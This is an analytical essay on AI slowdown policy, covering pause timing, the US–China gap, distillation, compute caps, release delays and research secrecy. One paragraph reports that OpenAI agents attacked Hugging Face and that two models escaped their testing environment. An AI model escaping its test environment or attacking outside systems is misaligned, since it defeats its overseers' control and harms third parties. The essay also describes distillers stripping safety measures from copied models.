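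The case for a surgical pause assumes that safety researchers achieve more with stronger models. Belrose supports this by noting that alignment researchers had nothing like a general AI system to study before GPT-3 appeared in 2020. She considers most of their theoretical work from that period useless or misleading. Daniel Filan replied that some of it had been right and had anticipated the direction of later research. The few alignment researchers whom Alexander asked in 2023 said they were still fully occupied with GPT-4, so a pause at that point would not have left them idle.

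Slowing down late in development also has a direct advantage. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) argues that going too fast is most dangerous at that stage, and that the AI systems available then could help with alignment and government. It criticises rules that limit research to a fixed share of a company's compute, because most of the time they gain comes when AI is less capable.

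Gan compares early and late pauses, assuming that the developer repeats its original path with a delay after a pause rather than catching up. A 12-month pause that moves research compute into safety work reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15% if it comes at the start, and no later start lowers it further. Knowledge gained early protects every later model. A late pause comes after much of the danger has passed, and the developer spends it with a more dangerous model already built.

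Waiting helps noticeably only when Gan assumes both that stronger models triple the productivity of safety research and that half of what people learn early on stops being useful later. The best starting date is then month 9.2, and the pause leaves a 27% chance of catastrophe instead of 30%. Tripling productivity alone doesn't change the best date.

Gan's "start" is the moment when AI can already automate software engineering, far beyond what it could do in 2023, so these results don't justify a pause at just any early date. If researchers could learn little from the models of 2023, as Amodei has said, a pause then would have been much less useful than one at Gan's "start". Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger at either stage, and Gan's figure comes from forecasters' judgment.

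### The critical window

Calero thinks preparation is most useful in a range of AI capability that he calls a critical window. AI in that range is similar enough to dangerous AI for people to study the problem properly, but is not yet very dangerous itself. A slowdown should therefore lengthen the time that developers spend in the window. A short pause before the window only postpones their arrival, and if they are still catching up when they reach it, they pass through faster than they would have without the pause.

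Suppose, for illustration, that the window covers a tenfold increase in effective compute. At the growth rate used above, 17.5-fold a year, developers would normally cross the window in 9.7 months. If a one-year cap on the size of runs ended just as they reached it, the fivefold jump would take them through most of it, and they would cross the rest in 2.9 months. If a limit instead halved their growth rate throughout the window, they would take 19 months.

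Nobody knows where the window begins, and there may be several for different risks. Calero therefore favours limits that rise gradually and that regulators can tighten or relax as evidence comes in, especially caps and taxes on companies' research compute. Stopping too early would freeze AI at a stage where people can learn little, including about where the window is. Adjustable limits make mistakes easier to correct, but regulators still need good tests to recognise the window in time.

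A longer window also gives thieves more time to steal a model and criminals more time to misuse one, so the extra time helps only if people use it to prepare. Calero accepts that a complete pause would be better in some circumstances, for example if danger arrived suddenly with no warning signs, or if preparation took so long that no gradual slowdown could provide enough time. He is unsure whether slowing down will ever be desirable.

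### Limits that leave less to release

Limiting the supply of chips deals directly with the largest part of the overhang. Stein-Perlman notes that measures which make compute more expensive, or slow the spread of ideas, clearly do not store up capacity the way a cap on training does. But chips have many other uses, which Belrose thinks makes them politically much harder to restrict. Calero rejects limits on building chip factories because the collateral damage would be overwhelming.

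Lifting a cap gradually avoids the jump, but Belrose objects that the computing power developers can legally use would still grow faster than it would have without the pause. She is right if the cap eventually disappears and developers return to their old path. After a one-year cap, the largest run would have to grow about 11-fold a year to return to that path in two years, or 6.9-fold a year to return in five, compared with the normal fivefold. If the cap never rises faster than fivefold a year, growth never exceeds the old rate, but the cap has to stay in place and developers always have five times as much compute as they may use in a single run.

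Developers could also use the extra chips for other things. In Gan's scenario, compute quadruples during a one-year pause, so a developer can then repeat its original path with an eighth of its compute instead of half. It can use the rest for safety research or to serve customers. A regulator would have to check that the safety research was not also improving capabilities, and Gan notes that safety and capabilities research are hard to tell apart.

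The most useful missing evidence is a measure of how strongly developers rebound after a real delay. A good historical parallel would have to be a technology with a steadily growing input whose growth was interrupted by an outside event. Stein-Perlman doubts that there is one. AI companies' voluntary delays are too short to help. If the largest possible training run grows fivefold a year, it grows only about 20% in six weeks, which would be hard to distinguish from the ordinary variation between successive models.

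## Whether slowing one group of developers helps less careful ones

A measure that restrains some AI developers can help the others. Customers, researchers and chips may move to the unrestrained developers, a shift known as displacement. Displacement raises the risk from AI if those developers are less careful and keep most of their speed. Both conditions are easier to assess if rivalry between companies in one country is considered separately from rivalry between the United States and China.

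### Between companies in one country

If one American company slows down alone, its rivals can take over much of the computing power and many of the researchers it gives up. Amazon, one of the largest cloud providers, expects to be short of computing power this year and next, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. When chips are that scarce, another company will buy any that a cautious developer declines. Researchers also change employers easily. Anson Ho notes in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that the richest companies often poach them from the others.

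Rivals also lose something when a leader slows, because they learn from what it builds. Ho cites o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Several companies produced similar models within months, sometimes with several times less compute. But the top American companies are only a few months apart and make discoveries of their own, so the others lose little when one of them slows. Displacement is therefore a strong objection to measures that bind a single company, such as a boycott or a voluntary pledge. A law that covers every frontier developer in the country largely avoids this problem, but leaves developers abroad free to continue.

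### How far behind Chinese developers are

Since 2023, the best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months, according to Epoch AI. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months. Epoch combines the results of many tests into a single score, then measures each day's gap as the time since the best American score was last at or below that day's best Chinese score. It treats scores within one point as equal. The 14-month gap dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4.

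This is a backward-looking gap. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01, distinguishes it from a forward-looking gap, the time China would need to reach today's American level. The forward-looking gap is a forecast that depends on future chips, talent and AI tools.

Epoch's data end in December 2025, and the gap seems to have narrowed afterwards. According to NDTV, the UK's AI Security Institute found that leading Chinese models matched American ones released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. Those models were open-weight, meaning their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run and alter them. A separate Epoch AI comparison finds that the best open-weight models have been four months behind since January 2026. By November, however, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s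 AI ambitions are under threat* was reporting that the gap could grow to nine months because Chinese companies were losing access to rented chips and to American models.

Some reports describe a much smaller gap. War on the Rocks, a defence publication, cites a difference of 2.7% on the Arena leaderboard, down from 17% in 2023. Arena ranks models by users' votes, and a percentage difference in ratings can't be converted into months.

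The true lead may be larger than these comparisons suggest, because they date models by public release. Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models in-house for months, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, adds about two months to the lead to account for this.

### How much Chinese developers gain by following

In late 2026, ChinaTalk analysed what would happen to Chinese AI if the United States slowed down. It relied on an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. The top American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, IFP calculates that this advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. It then estimates that Chinese developers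 recover about 6.5 of those months through distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. 80,000 Hours compares the benefit of distillation to having four times as many chips.

These numbers are consistent if each doubling of compute is worth 3.25 months. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, or 13 months, and a fourfold gain is two doublings, or 6.5 months. The growth rates used earlier for chips and algorithms combine to 17.5-fold a year, which gives a similar result of 11.6 months of progress for a 16-fold difference.

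The distillation estimate is less certain. IFP based it partly on experiments in which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained smaller models on the outputs of R1, its reasoning model. Ho also examined those experiments, in which distillation had the same effect as several times more training compute on a test of difficult science questions, and orders of magnitude more on a mathematics test. From this and other patchy evidence, Ho tentatively guesses that distillation makes compute several times more effective across a broad range of tasks. IFP's estimate of a fourfold gain is consistent with that, but the two estimates share some of their evidence, so neither confirms the other.

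Chinese companies value distillation. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports Anthropic's finding that five of them collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. The number of messages doesn't show how much the companies gained. Saif Khan, an analyst in Washington, estimates that the gap between American and Chinese AI could almost double without distillation, but he starts from a gap of three to six months.

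ChinaTalk prefers to call the whole process "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding close behind another rider. Chinese developers can buy datasets and training environments cheaply, months after American companies paid a premium for them. They can also read about new techniques or steal secrets. ChinaTalk therefore suspects that following saves China slightly more than 6.5 months, and that without it China would be 13 to 14 months behind.

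Ho is more sceptical about copied ideas, because copying happens in both directions. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a claim that the American company Thinking Machines used a Chinese model to generate early training data.

Chinese developers may also be closer to American ones than their compute predicts because they use it more efficiently. ChinaTalk and Ho both doubt this, since companies with more compute can run more experiments and probably have the best researchers. But if efficiency gains that Chinese developers made themselves explain part of the six-month difference between the predicted and actual lag, then following American developers explains less of it, and slowing American developers would slow Chinese ones less.

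### Limits on compute and automated research

In ChinaTalk's first scenario, the United States restricts either the compute its developers use or their use of AI to automate AI research. ChinaTalk expects this to shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it, because each step up in capability requires multiplying the compute used, so a company that gives up half its compute falls behind by only one doubling.

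The table extends IFP's figures to larger cuts. It assumes that Chinese compute keeps growing as before and that following the leader still halves the lead that compute would otherwise produce. The lead would shrink gradually towards these values.

| Share of research compute that American developers keep | Lead from compute alone, in months | Lead after Chinese developers recover half |
|---|---|---|
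| 100% | 13 | 6.5 |
| 50% | 9.8 | 4.9 |
| 25% | 6.5 | 3.3 |
| 10% | 2.2 | 1.1 |

If following the leader instead made up a fixed 6.5 months, American developers would lose their lead once they were down to a quarter of their research compute. It is more plausible that following makes up a share of the gap, because a developer gains little by copying a model that is barely better than its own.

ChinaTalk's conclusion looks reasonable for moderate limits but doubtful for severe ones. For example, one option from AI Futures Project would reserve 70% of a company's compute for serving customers and 25% for safety research that it must publish, leaving 5% for everything else. Ho reports that AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments, so this limit would cut their other research by about 90% or more. On these figures, the lead would fall to about a month. The project intends regulators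 to adjust the shares as they measure AI capabilities, so they could loosen the limit before the lead shrank that far.

New American rules could also widen the compute gap by restricting China's remote access to chips. According to Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*, IFP estimates that remote access provides nearly a quarter of China's chip supply. If the rules removed all of it, a 16-fold advantage would become 21-fold, adding about 1.3 months to the lead from compute.

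AI Futures Project suggests limiting automated research by letting companies use a model for AI research only once it is at least nine months old. Chinese developers are also about nine months behind the models that American companies have in-house, if ChinaTalk's estimate of two extra months is right. American researchers would therefore have AI tools about as good as China's, although the Americans could run many more copies. Ho considers the current benefit of such tools noticeable but not "game-changing", and expects it to grow. The rule would reduce the American lead only slightly today but could prevent it from becoming much larger later.

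Suppose a rule barred an American company from using a new model for AI research until nine months after training. If the company released the model after two months, Chinese researchers could use it for AI research seven months before the company could. ChinaTalk describes a grey market that already resells access to Anthropic's Claude models through foreign proxies. Closing this gap would require delaying the release as well.

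### Longer delays before release

In ChinaTalk's second scenario, American companies don't slow their research, but they test finished models for longer before releasing them. If learning from released American models saves Chinese developers about six months, and American companies hold models back for an extra six, Chinese developers lose about six months of new models to learn from. ChinaTalk expects the true gap between American and Chinese developers to hold steady or even widen.

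The true gap and the market gap would then diverge. Suppose American companies start nine months ahead in the models they have built and seven months ahead in the models they sell. The effect of an extra six-month hold depends on how far it sets Chinese developers back.

| Chinese developers fall behind by | American lead in models built | American lead in models on sale |
|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 9 months | 1 month |
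| 3 months | 12 months | 4 months |
| 6 months | 15 months | 7 months |

Public rankings could therefore show China catching up while the underlying gap grew. A government that watched only the rankings might abandon the policy for no good reason.

American companies would lose some income during the delay, but ChinaTalk doubts that it would all go to Chinese competitors. The six leading Chinese AI companies together earn only about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours.

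Withholding models from release doesn't slow the growth of capabilities, so it mainly addresses dangers that begin with release. A company can still lose control of an unreleased model during testing or use it to build a stronger one.

### When followers keep their speed

An American slowdown would slow Chinese developers less if they already depended less on American models. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect distillation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that these measures have cut the data collected by distillers by 90–99%. If the defences last, the American lead should grow, but Chinese developers would lose less from a later American slowdown.

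ChinaTalk doubts that defenses against copying AI models will be completely effective. Researchers have trained models to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. When a model writes software, the user can see the files it edits and the tests it runs, even if its reasoning is hidden. Developers can train on those actions and check the resulting code automatically. Chinese developers appear to have copied most in coding, which is also the skill most useful for automating AI research.

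Some Chinese developers want to stop copying. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned the company's AI division from distilling other companies' models. The Chinese outlet LatePost paraphrased him as saying that copying Claude could close the gap but would make it hard to overtake. Chinese companies have also made original advances, especially in efficiency, but American products have influenced what they choose to build. A source told AI Under Heaven that DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars if ChatGPT had not appeared.

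Theft would weaken the case for holding models back. Ordinary customers can't distill an unreleased model, but a spy who copied its parameters would get all its abilities at once. Holding a model back longer also makes it a more valuable target, because it would be further ahead of anything on sale.

If American developers stopped completely and Chinese ones continued, the American lead would eventually disappear. If China could still copy American models, it would catch up in about seven months at its present speed. With nothing to copy, it would advance more slowly as the benefits of following ran out. If this delayed it by the full six or seven months that following saves, it would catch up after about 13 or 14 months. These are rough bounds, since they use Epoch's estimate of the past gap as a forecast. They suggest that the United States could pause alone for several months without losing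 its lead, but probably not for several years.

### The dispute over going first

AI Futures Project favours starting with American limits and expanding them into an international agreement. It argues that the government could impose the limits now with little preparation, and that they would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. This reverses the order in its earlier plan, *AI 2040*, in which countries coordinated before serious domestic regulation. The project describes the new proposals as tentative and the product of about a week's work.

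Many American officials reject that order. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, put the lead at six to nine months in June, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), and has argued that every month counts. President Trump rejected a slowdown in September, telling reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to TechRadar. John Strand, who owns a security company, told TechRadar that one country's limits would be hard to sustain until China, the United States and the leading developers negotiated together.

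Security analysts often accept that China depends on American models but treat this as a problem to fix. CNAS (2026), a Washington defence think tank, warns that distillation gets around companies' defences against theft. Once one Chinese developer has distilled an American model, others can copy the abilities from that developer's model. Distillation also lets Chinese developers save scarce compute for other work. In a paper on AI competition in 2028, Anthropic argues for tighter controls on chips and distillation so that democracies gain a commanding lead and avoid a "neck-and-neck" race.

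These arguments are compatible with some slowing. A country that first cut off its followers could slow down for longer before they caught up, even though its restraint would influence them less. Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race* adds that China would be more likely to cooperate on safety if the United States were comfortably ahead. But a large lead might make China more suspicious. The same essay warns that a sustained advantage for either country could upset the balance of power, for example by letting it hack the other without fear of equal retaliation.

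Chinese commentators see the calls for slowing as an attempt to preserve American dominance. *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026), an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, relays analysts' comments to the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said no company would really slow down and each wanted the others to do so. The article also notes that Amodei combined his call to slow down with a request for tighter chip controls and action against distillation. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson called such warnings "fearmongering".

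These statements show that Beijing distrusts the proposal, but they are poor evidence of how Chinese companies would act if American ones slowed down. The government has left some room to negotiate over distillation. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports that Chinese officials defended the practice in July as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no firm commitment.

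### Whether the leaders are more careful

There is some evidence that Chinese developers take less care than American ones. Mint reports that smaller Chinese companies make no profit and must keep releasing models to raise money. This gives them a reason to hurry. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, so their developers can't withdraw them if they prove dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI, warns that distillers can copy a model's abilities without its safety measures. Anthropic says that Chinese companies have released near-frontier models without safeguards against misuse, though it competes with those companies and wants the government to act against them.

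China also regulates its AI developers. In ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment recalls that companies held back models for three to six months in 2023 while regulators wrote rules and processed the first approvals. Developers still have to run and submit many tests before release, but most of that work concerns political and social content. Sheehan thinks the same system leaves Beijing well prepared to regulate AI-enabled cyberattacks if it comes to see them as a comparable threat.

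The leading American developers have had serious failures of their own. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The host of CFR's *The Real AI Race Isn’t About Models. It’s About Compute* says OpenAI admitted that two of its models had escaped their testing environment. Axios reported in June that the Trump administration was still debating how to release two Anthropic models because of safety and national security concerns. Even a company known for caution can therefore build models that alarm its own government, though this doesn't show that Anthropic handled them carelessly.

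Incidents are an unreliable way to compare developers. A company that monitors its models closely and publishes what it finds will seem to have more accidents than one that does neither. The most capable models also create dangers that weaker ones can't, so a leader may have more serious incidents even if it takes more precautions. The OpenAI incident therefore doesn't show that Chinese developers are safer, though it does show that a developer can be ahead and say that safety matters without being careful.

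Even if the leading developers are more careful, their progress can help less careful ones, who can copy a stronger model sooner if a leader builds it sooner. 80,000 Hours expects China to match Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model that first raised serious national-security concerns, within months. Slowing the leaders also slows the followers for as long as the followers depend on them.

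## Withholding research and models

Rivals learn from what the leading developers publish and sell, so the leaders could slow them by sharing less. This would also keep dangerous tools away from criminals and terrorists. A developer can withhold four things, and the case for secrecy differs for each.

| What a developer can withhold | Whom this mainly holds back | What others lose |
|---|---|---|
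| Ideas and methods | Rival developers with the skill and chips to use them | The chance to check the research and build on it |
| Model weights (the trained parameters) | People who could run a model but couldn't afford to train one | The freedom to study and alter the model |
| Access to a finished model | Customers, including criminals and companies that practise distillation | A useful product, and the chance to test it |
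| Information about what a model can do | Rivals trying to judge how close the race is | Time to prepare |

A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse dangerous requests and cut off customers who misuse it. Once others have the weights, it can do neither. Nobody can recall published ideas either, but they help fewer people. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, point out that a new insight mainly helps experts who could almost have reached it themselves. Code helps less skilled people, and weights help people without the money to train a model. Information about a model's capabilities gives attackers little practical help, but governments need it to prepare.

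### The fission secret

In 1933 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilárd began looking for a way to release the energy in atomic nuclei. He realised that if a nucleus struck by a neutron gave off two more, the result could be a chain reaction of enormous power. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) describes his long effort to keep such research secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in Britain, the United States and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. Leading British physicists thought a chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the mechanisms he had in mind at the time. They also considered secrecy alien to science.

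The question of secrecy arose again in January 1939, after the discovery of uranium fission, the splitting of uranium nuclei by neutrons. Szilárd, by then in New York, asked Enrico Fermi at Columbia University to keep fission work secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, which he considered unlikely, while Szilárd thought it meant assuming that a chain reaction would work and taking precautions.

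By mid-March, groups at Columbia and in Paris had both found that fission releases neutrons. Fermi gave way to colleagues who wanted to delay publication, but the Paris group, led by Frédéric Joliot, published. The exact number of neutrons was still unpublished, so Szilárd's circle proposed to Joliot that physicists send papers to journals as usual, to prove who was first, but that the journals delay printing them. Meanwhile, laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Leading British and American physicists agreed to cooperate.

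Joliot refused. He believed in the international fellowship of scientists, doubted that everyone would keep the pact, and thought that bombs were many years away. If somebody else published first, his team might also lose the funding it needed to develop nuclear power. According to Weart, a mistaken press report had convinced the French that the key result was already public in America. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's official account, attributes his refusal to a letter that an American journal received before all the Americans had joined the pact.

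The refusal of one group, the French, was enough to defeat the scheme. On 22 April 1939 they published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The estimate was too high, but it convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and official research programmes followed.

American physicists kept some later results secret. In spring 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it a suitable moderator, the material that slows neutrons so that a reactor can sustain a chain reaction. Fermi lost his temper when Szilárd asked him not to publish, but George Pegram, a senior Columbia physicist, persuaded him to keep the result secret. Later that year, German scientists wrongly concluded that carbon absorbs too many neutrons. They turned to deuterium, a rare form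 of hydrogen, but never obtained enough of it. Weart thinks publishing the carbon result might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

That summer the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded journal editors to send fission papers to a committee of scientists before printing them. The committee let harmless papers through and circulated sensitive ones to a limited group. Within a few weeks it controlled all American publication on fission, without government involvement.

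But while the silence hid the results, it also revealed that the subject was important. The Linda Hall Library, an American science library, recounts that in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov looked for recent articles on fission and found that British, American and German scientists had published none for two years. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin, urging him to start a Soviet programme.

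AI developers would find such a pact harder to keep. In March 1939 only two groups in the world were doing the crucial experiment, and by the summer of 1940 reluctant scientists had accepted censorship because of the war. AI research has far more participants, and its results bring immediate commercial rewards.

### GPT-2 and staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs, in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). It feared that people would use the model to produce fake news, impersonate others in emails or automate online abuse, so it published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters. It released the version with 355 million parameters in May, the one with 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

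*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that OpenAI used the time between releases to study the risks of each version before publishing a larger one. Four outside institutions studied misuse, bias and ways to detect machine-written text. Some other developers copied this caution. The makers of Grover, a similar model designed to generate fake news for research, at first withheld their largest version.

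The delay did not stop people from reproducing GPT-2. A student in Munich built his own version and, after talking to researchers, decided not to publish it. Two master's students at Brown University published theirs, partly to show that anyone could do the same.

OpenAI monitored public forums and found no direct misuse of GPT-2. A few people discussed misusing it, but they seemed to lack the skill, and OpenAI could not see what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing. The absence of observed misuse is weak evidence that the delay prevented harm. People could already download the smaller versions, and OpenAI found no misuse of those either, so the danger may have been small.

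Critics objected to the way OpenAI made the announcement. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reports that some researchers called the decision a smart precaution and others a publicity stunt. The digital-rights group EFF warned against hinting at dangers without providing evidence. Solaiman and colleagues believe that media attention prompted the online talk of misuse. If they are right, announcing that a model is too dangerous to release can draw the attention of people who might misuse it.

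Staged release also fails if the model leaks. In 2022 Stability AI first let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on the company's servers, and planned to publish the weights later. The weights leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), which notes that serious research on a system's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years.

### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

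Many critics of OpenAI's decision borrowed their arguments from computer security, where researchers usually publish the flaws they find in software after giving its makers time to fix them. Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether the same practice suits AI. They argue that publication helps attackers only if they can use the knowledge and would not have obtained it anyway. It most helps those in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply a discovery but not to make it. Defenders gain if the knowledge is new to them and points to a working defence that they can put in place at a reasonable cost.

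Software flaws meet these conditions well. Programmers can often write a fix within weeks, computers install it automatically, and attackers might have found the flaw on their own. Locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole system by hand. For nuclear weapons, publication favours attackers almost entirely, because the design of a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone protect people from a nuclear explosion.

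Shevlane and Dafoe consider much AI research more like research on locks than on software, because the weaknesses it exposes are hard to fix. They describe criminals who used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone. The attack worked because people recognise one another by voice, and no software update can change that. Automatic detectors also have limits. When the developers of Grover, a model that writes fake news, filtered out the articles a detector could recognise, the remaining ones were harder to detect. Checking telephone calls for fake voices might require widespread surveillance and would sometimes flag real people.

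They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes security worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publication does in software security. They count only deliberate misuse and leave out benefits such as economic growth and scientific progress, so a paper that slightly helps attackers could still be worth publishing.

Researchers often justify publishing by saying that someone else would soon publish the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this excuse and tell researchers to ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. That is a good way to choose a common rule, but until such a rule exists, a developer that withholds a result on its own achieves less if a rival is likely to publish it.

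Their 2020 argument depends on the kind of misuse. Some newer AI models can find flaws in software, and software makers can fix those flaws if they get to use the model before attackers do. This supports giving defenders access first and releasing the model more widely later. Early access helps defenders less when a model helps people make pathogens, since a vaccine may take years to develop or prove impossible. There is a stronger case for permanently limiting the dangerous abilities of such a model.

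### Restricted access and open weights

Developers still stage releases when they keep a new model in-house for months before selling it. How much time this gives others to fix flaws in their software depends on how far behind the best open-weight models are, which is about four months on Epoch AI's measure. If a company gives software makers access to a model three months before general sale, and the four-month gap holds, the software makers have about seven months to fix flaws before anyone can run an equally capable model without the company's safeguards. That is enough time for many software updates, but not for replacing old equipment that nobody can update remotely.

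The gap in a particular dangerous skill could be shorter or longer than the average across many tests. It could also grow if companies delay general sale of their models, since open-weight developers that rely on distillation would have to wait for access to the new models. However, a company that delays selling its own model cannot control what open-weight developers publish.

### The unilateralist's curse

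When several developers have made the same dangerous discovery, it stays secret only if none of them publishes it. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show why publication is likely even if all the developers mean well. Each developer judges independently whether publishing would do more good than harm, so a harmful discovery gets published if just one of them wrongly decides that it would.

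Suppose that five developers each have an independent 10% chance of making this mistake. Each has a 90% chance of judging correctly, so the chance that all five do is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 59%. The chance that at least one publishes is therefore 41%. In general, with N developers who each have a chance p of error, it is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

With ten developers instead of five, it rises to 65%.

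These figures assume that the developers make their mistakes independently. If they rely on the same evidence, they will often be wrong together, which lowers the chance that somebody publishes. If all five always reached the same conclusion, that chance would be 10%. But the model also leaves out self-interest, which gives a developer that expects to gain customers or prestige another reason to publish.

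One remedy is for each developer to be more cautious than it would be if it were the only one. In one of the paper's examples, a single decision-maker should act whenever its estimate of the benefit is positive, but when there are four, each should act only if its estimate exceeds zero by at least the typical size of its errors.

Developers can also decide together. If the five in the example took a majority vote, at least three would have to be wrong for a harmful publication to go ahead, and the chance of that is 0.9%. If each instead had a veto and a 10% chance of wrongly opposing a beneficial publication, they would block it 41% of the time. Deciding together is also harder when the question is whether to disclose a discovery, because developers may have to reveal it to one another before they can vote.

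A government could take the decision about whether to publish away from developers. Stein-Perlman lists, as one way to slow AI, a "born secret" rule that would make research secret as soon as somebody produced it. This would prevent a single developer from publishing by mistake, but every decision would depend on the judgement of the officials in charge, and they could not stop publication abroad.

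As an objection to their own advice, Bostrom and colleagues note that many people who acted against their colleagues' wishes seem to have done good. They mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the hopelessness of the US military position in Vietnam, although most people with access presumably opposed a leak. They answer that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that people in the past may have conformed too much for other reasons. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, builds on the objection.

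Ellsberg revealed what a government knew about its own failures, and the public could use that information but couldn't harm anyone with it. His example is a good argument for letting employees disclose that a company is hiding a danger, but not for letting one employee publish the weights of a model that could help people make a biological weapon.

### Openness in a close race

Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, expects that AI would advance only modestly faster if developers promptly published their code and methods. He is more concerned about the last stage of a race to build AI that exceeds human abilities, when competitors with the same methods would be close together and the leader could not pause without losing its lead. If a finished system needed another six months of work to make it controllable, a careless team might overtake a careful one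 that did the work. It would be just as hard for a team to adopt a safety measure that made its system run a hundred times slower.

The argument applies less to research published long before that stage, because others would probably have learned of it by then anyway. A developer could therefore publish freely at first and stop later. Bostrom notes that this would weaken one of the main reasons for openness, since competitors who know a developer can stop sharing have little reason to trust its promise to share the benefits of advanced AI.

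Secrecy also makes it harder to hire good researchers. They build their reputations by publishing, so many prefer employers that allow it. Grace suggests a journal that would check results and announce that they exist without giving the details. It would also record who got each result first, release that record later, and pay researchers for taking part.

Grace modelled the idea on the physicists' censorship of 1940 but was unsure whether the physicists had been paid. Weart reports that Szilárd proposed extra pay for young physicists, who had not yet made their names, but the government committee he approached did almost nothing. Breit's committee offered authors eventual publication, with the original date of the paper and an acknowledgement of their public spirit. An AI journal with similar terms could help researchers who want credit, but it would do less for a company that publishes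 its model weights to attract customers.

### How secrecy can backfire

Secrecy can hide mistakes as well as dangerous knowledge. Bostrom argues that developers deceive themselves more easily about safety than about capability, because they get more objective feedback on what their systems can do. Outsiders are less likely to share the same blind spots, and they may care more about the public good. If secrecy keeps them from examining the work, a developer could release an unsafe system that they would have warned against.

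Bostrom considers openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", as long as it doesn't reveal too much else. This condition is hard to meet when the same research improves both safety and capabilities. A company that protects everything of commercial value will probably keep some safety findings to itself, and its rivals' systems will then be less safe than they could have been. In Grace's example, a careful developer makes a reckless rival's AI safer, but this can happen only if the rival can see the safety research.

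Giving selected outsiders private access solves part of the problem. OpenAI did this with GPT-2, although it had to negotiate at length over legal terms. Testers who depend on a company for access may hesitate to report embarrassing results. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) therefore proposes a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access. Testers would have less reason to fear losing access, and the company could not pick only those likely to approve. But a small group of testers will miss some uses that the public would find.

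Another objection is that secrecy concentrates power. If a few companies keep the best models and methods to themselves, they may control most of the benefits and have more influence than governments. Bostrom quotes Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that the best defence against misuse is to "empower as many people as possible to have AI".

Bostrom accepts that openness makes a monopoly less likely, but he sees other dangers in spreading powerful AI widely. If attacking is easier than defending, an attack becomes more likely as more people get powerful AI. Systems built from the same published code may also share a flaw, so they might not keep one another in check. Publishing methods would do little for people without many chips, because the groups with the most computing power could still build the strongest models. Publishing weights spreads power further, since users need only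 enough hardware to run the model, but it also gives criminals a model that nobody can withdraw.

Secrecy about what models can do is the hardest kind to defend on safety grounds. Governments that don't know how capable the models are cannot prepare for them or judge when to intervene. Bostrom warns that publishing this information could make close rivals race harder, so a developer might instead report its results in confidence to a government and to those who must build defences. Officials would still need a way to check these reports, because a company has an interest in playing down a danger that might lead to new restrictions.

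## Grants, taxes and liability

Foundations and governments can refuse to fund risky AI work, or pay for research that makes AI safer. Governments can also tax dangerous activities, and courts can make developers pay for harm they cause. These measures change the cost of AI development but don't forbid any of it, so a developer can continue risky work if it finds other funding or can afford to pay.

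### Putting safer technology first

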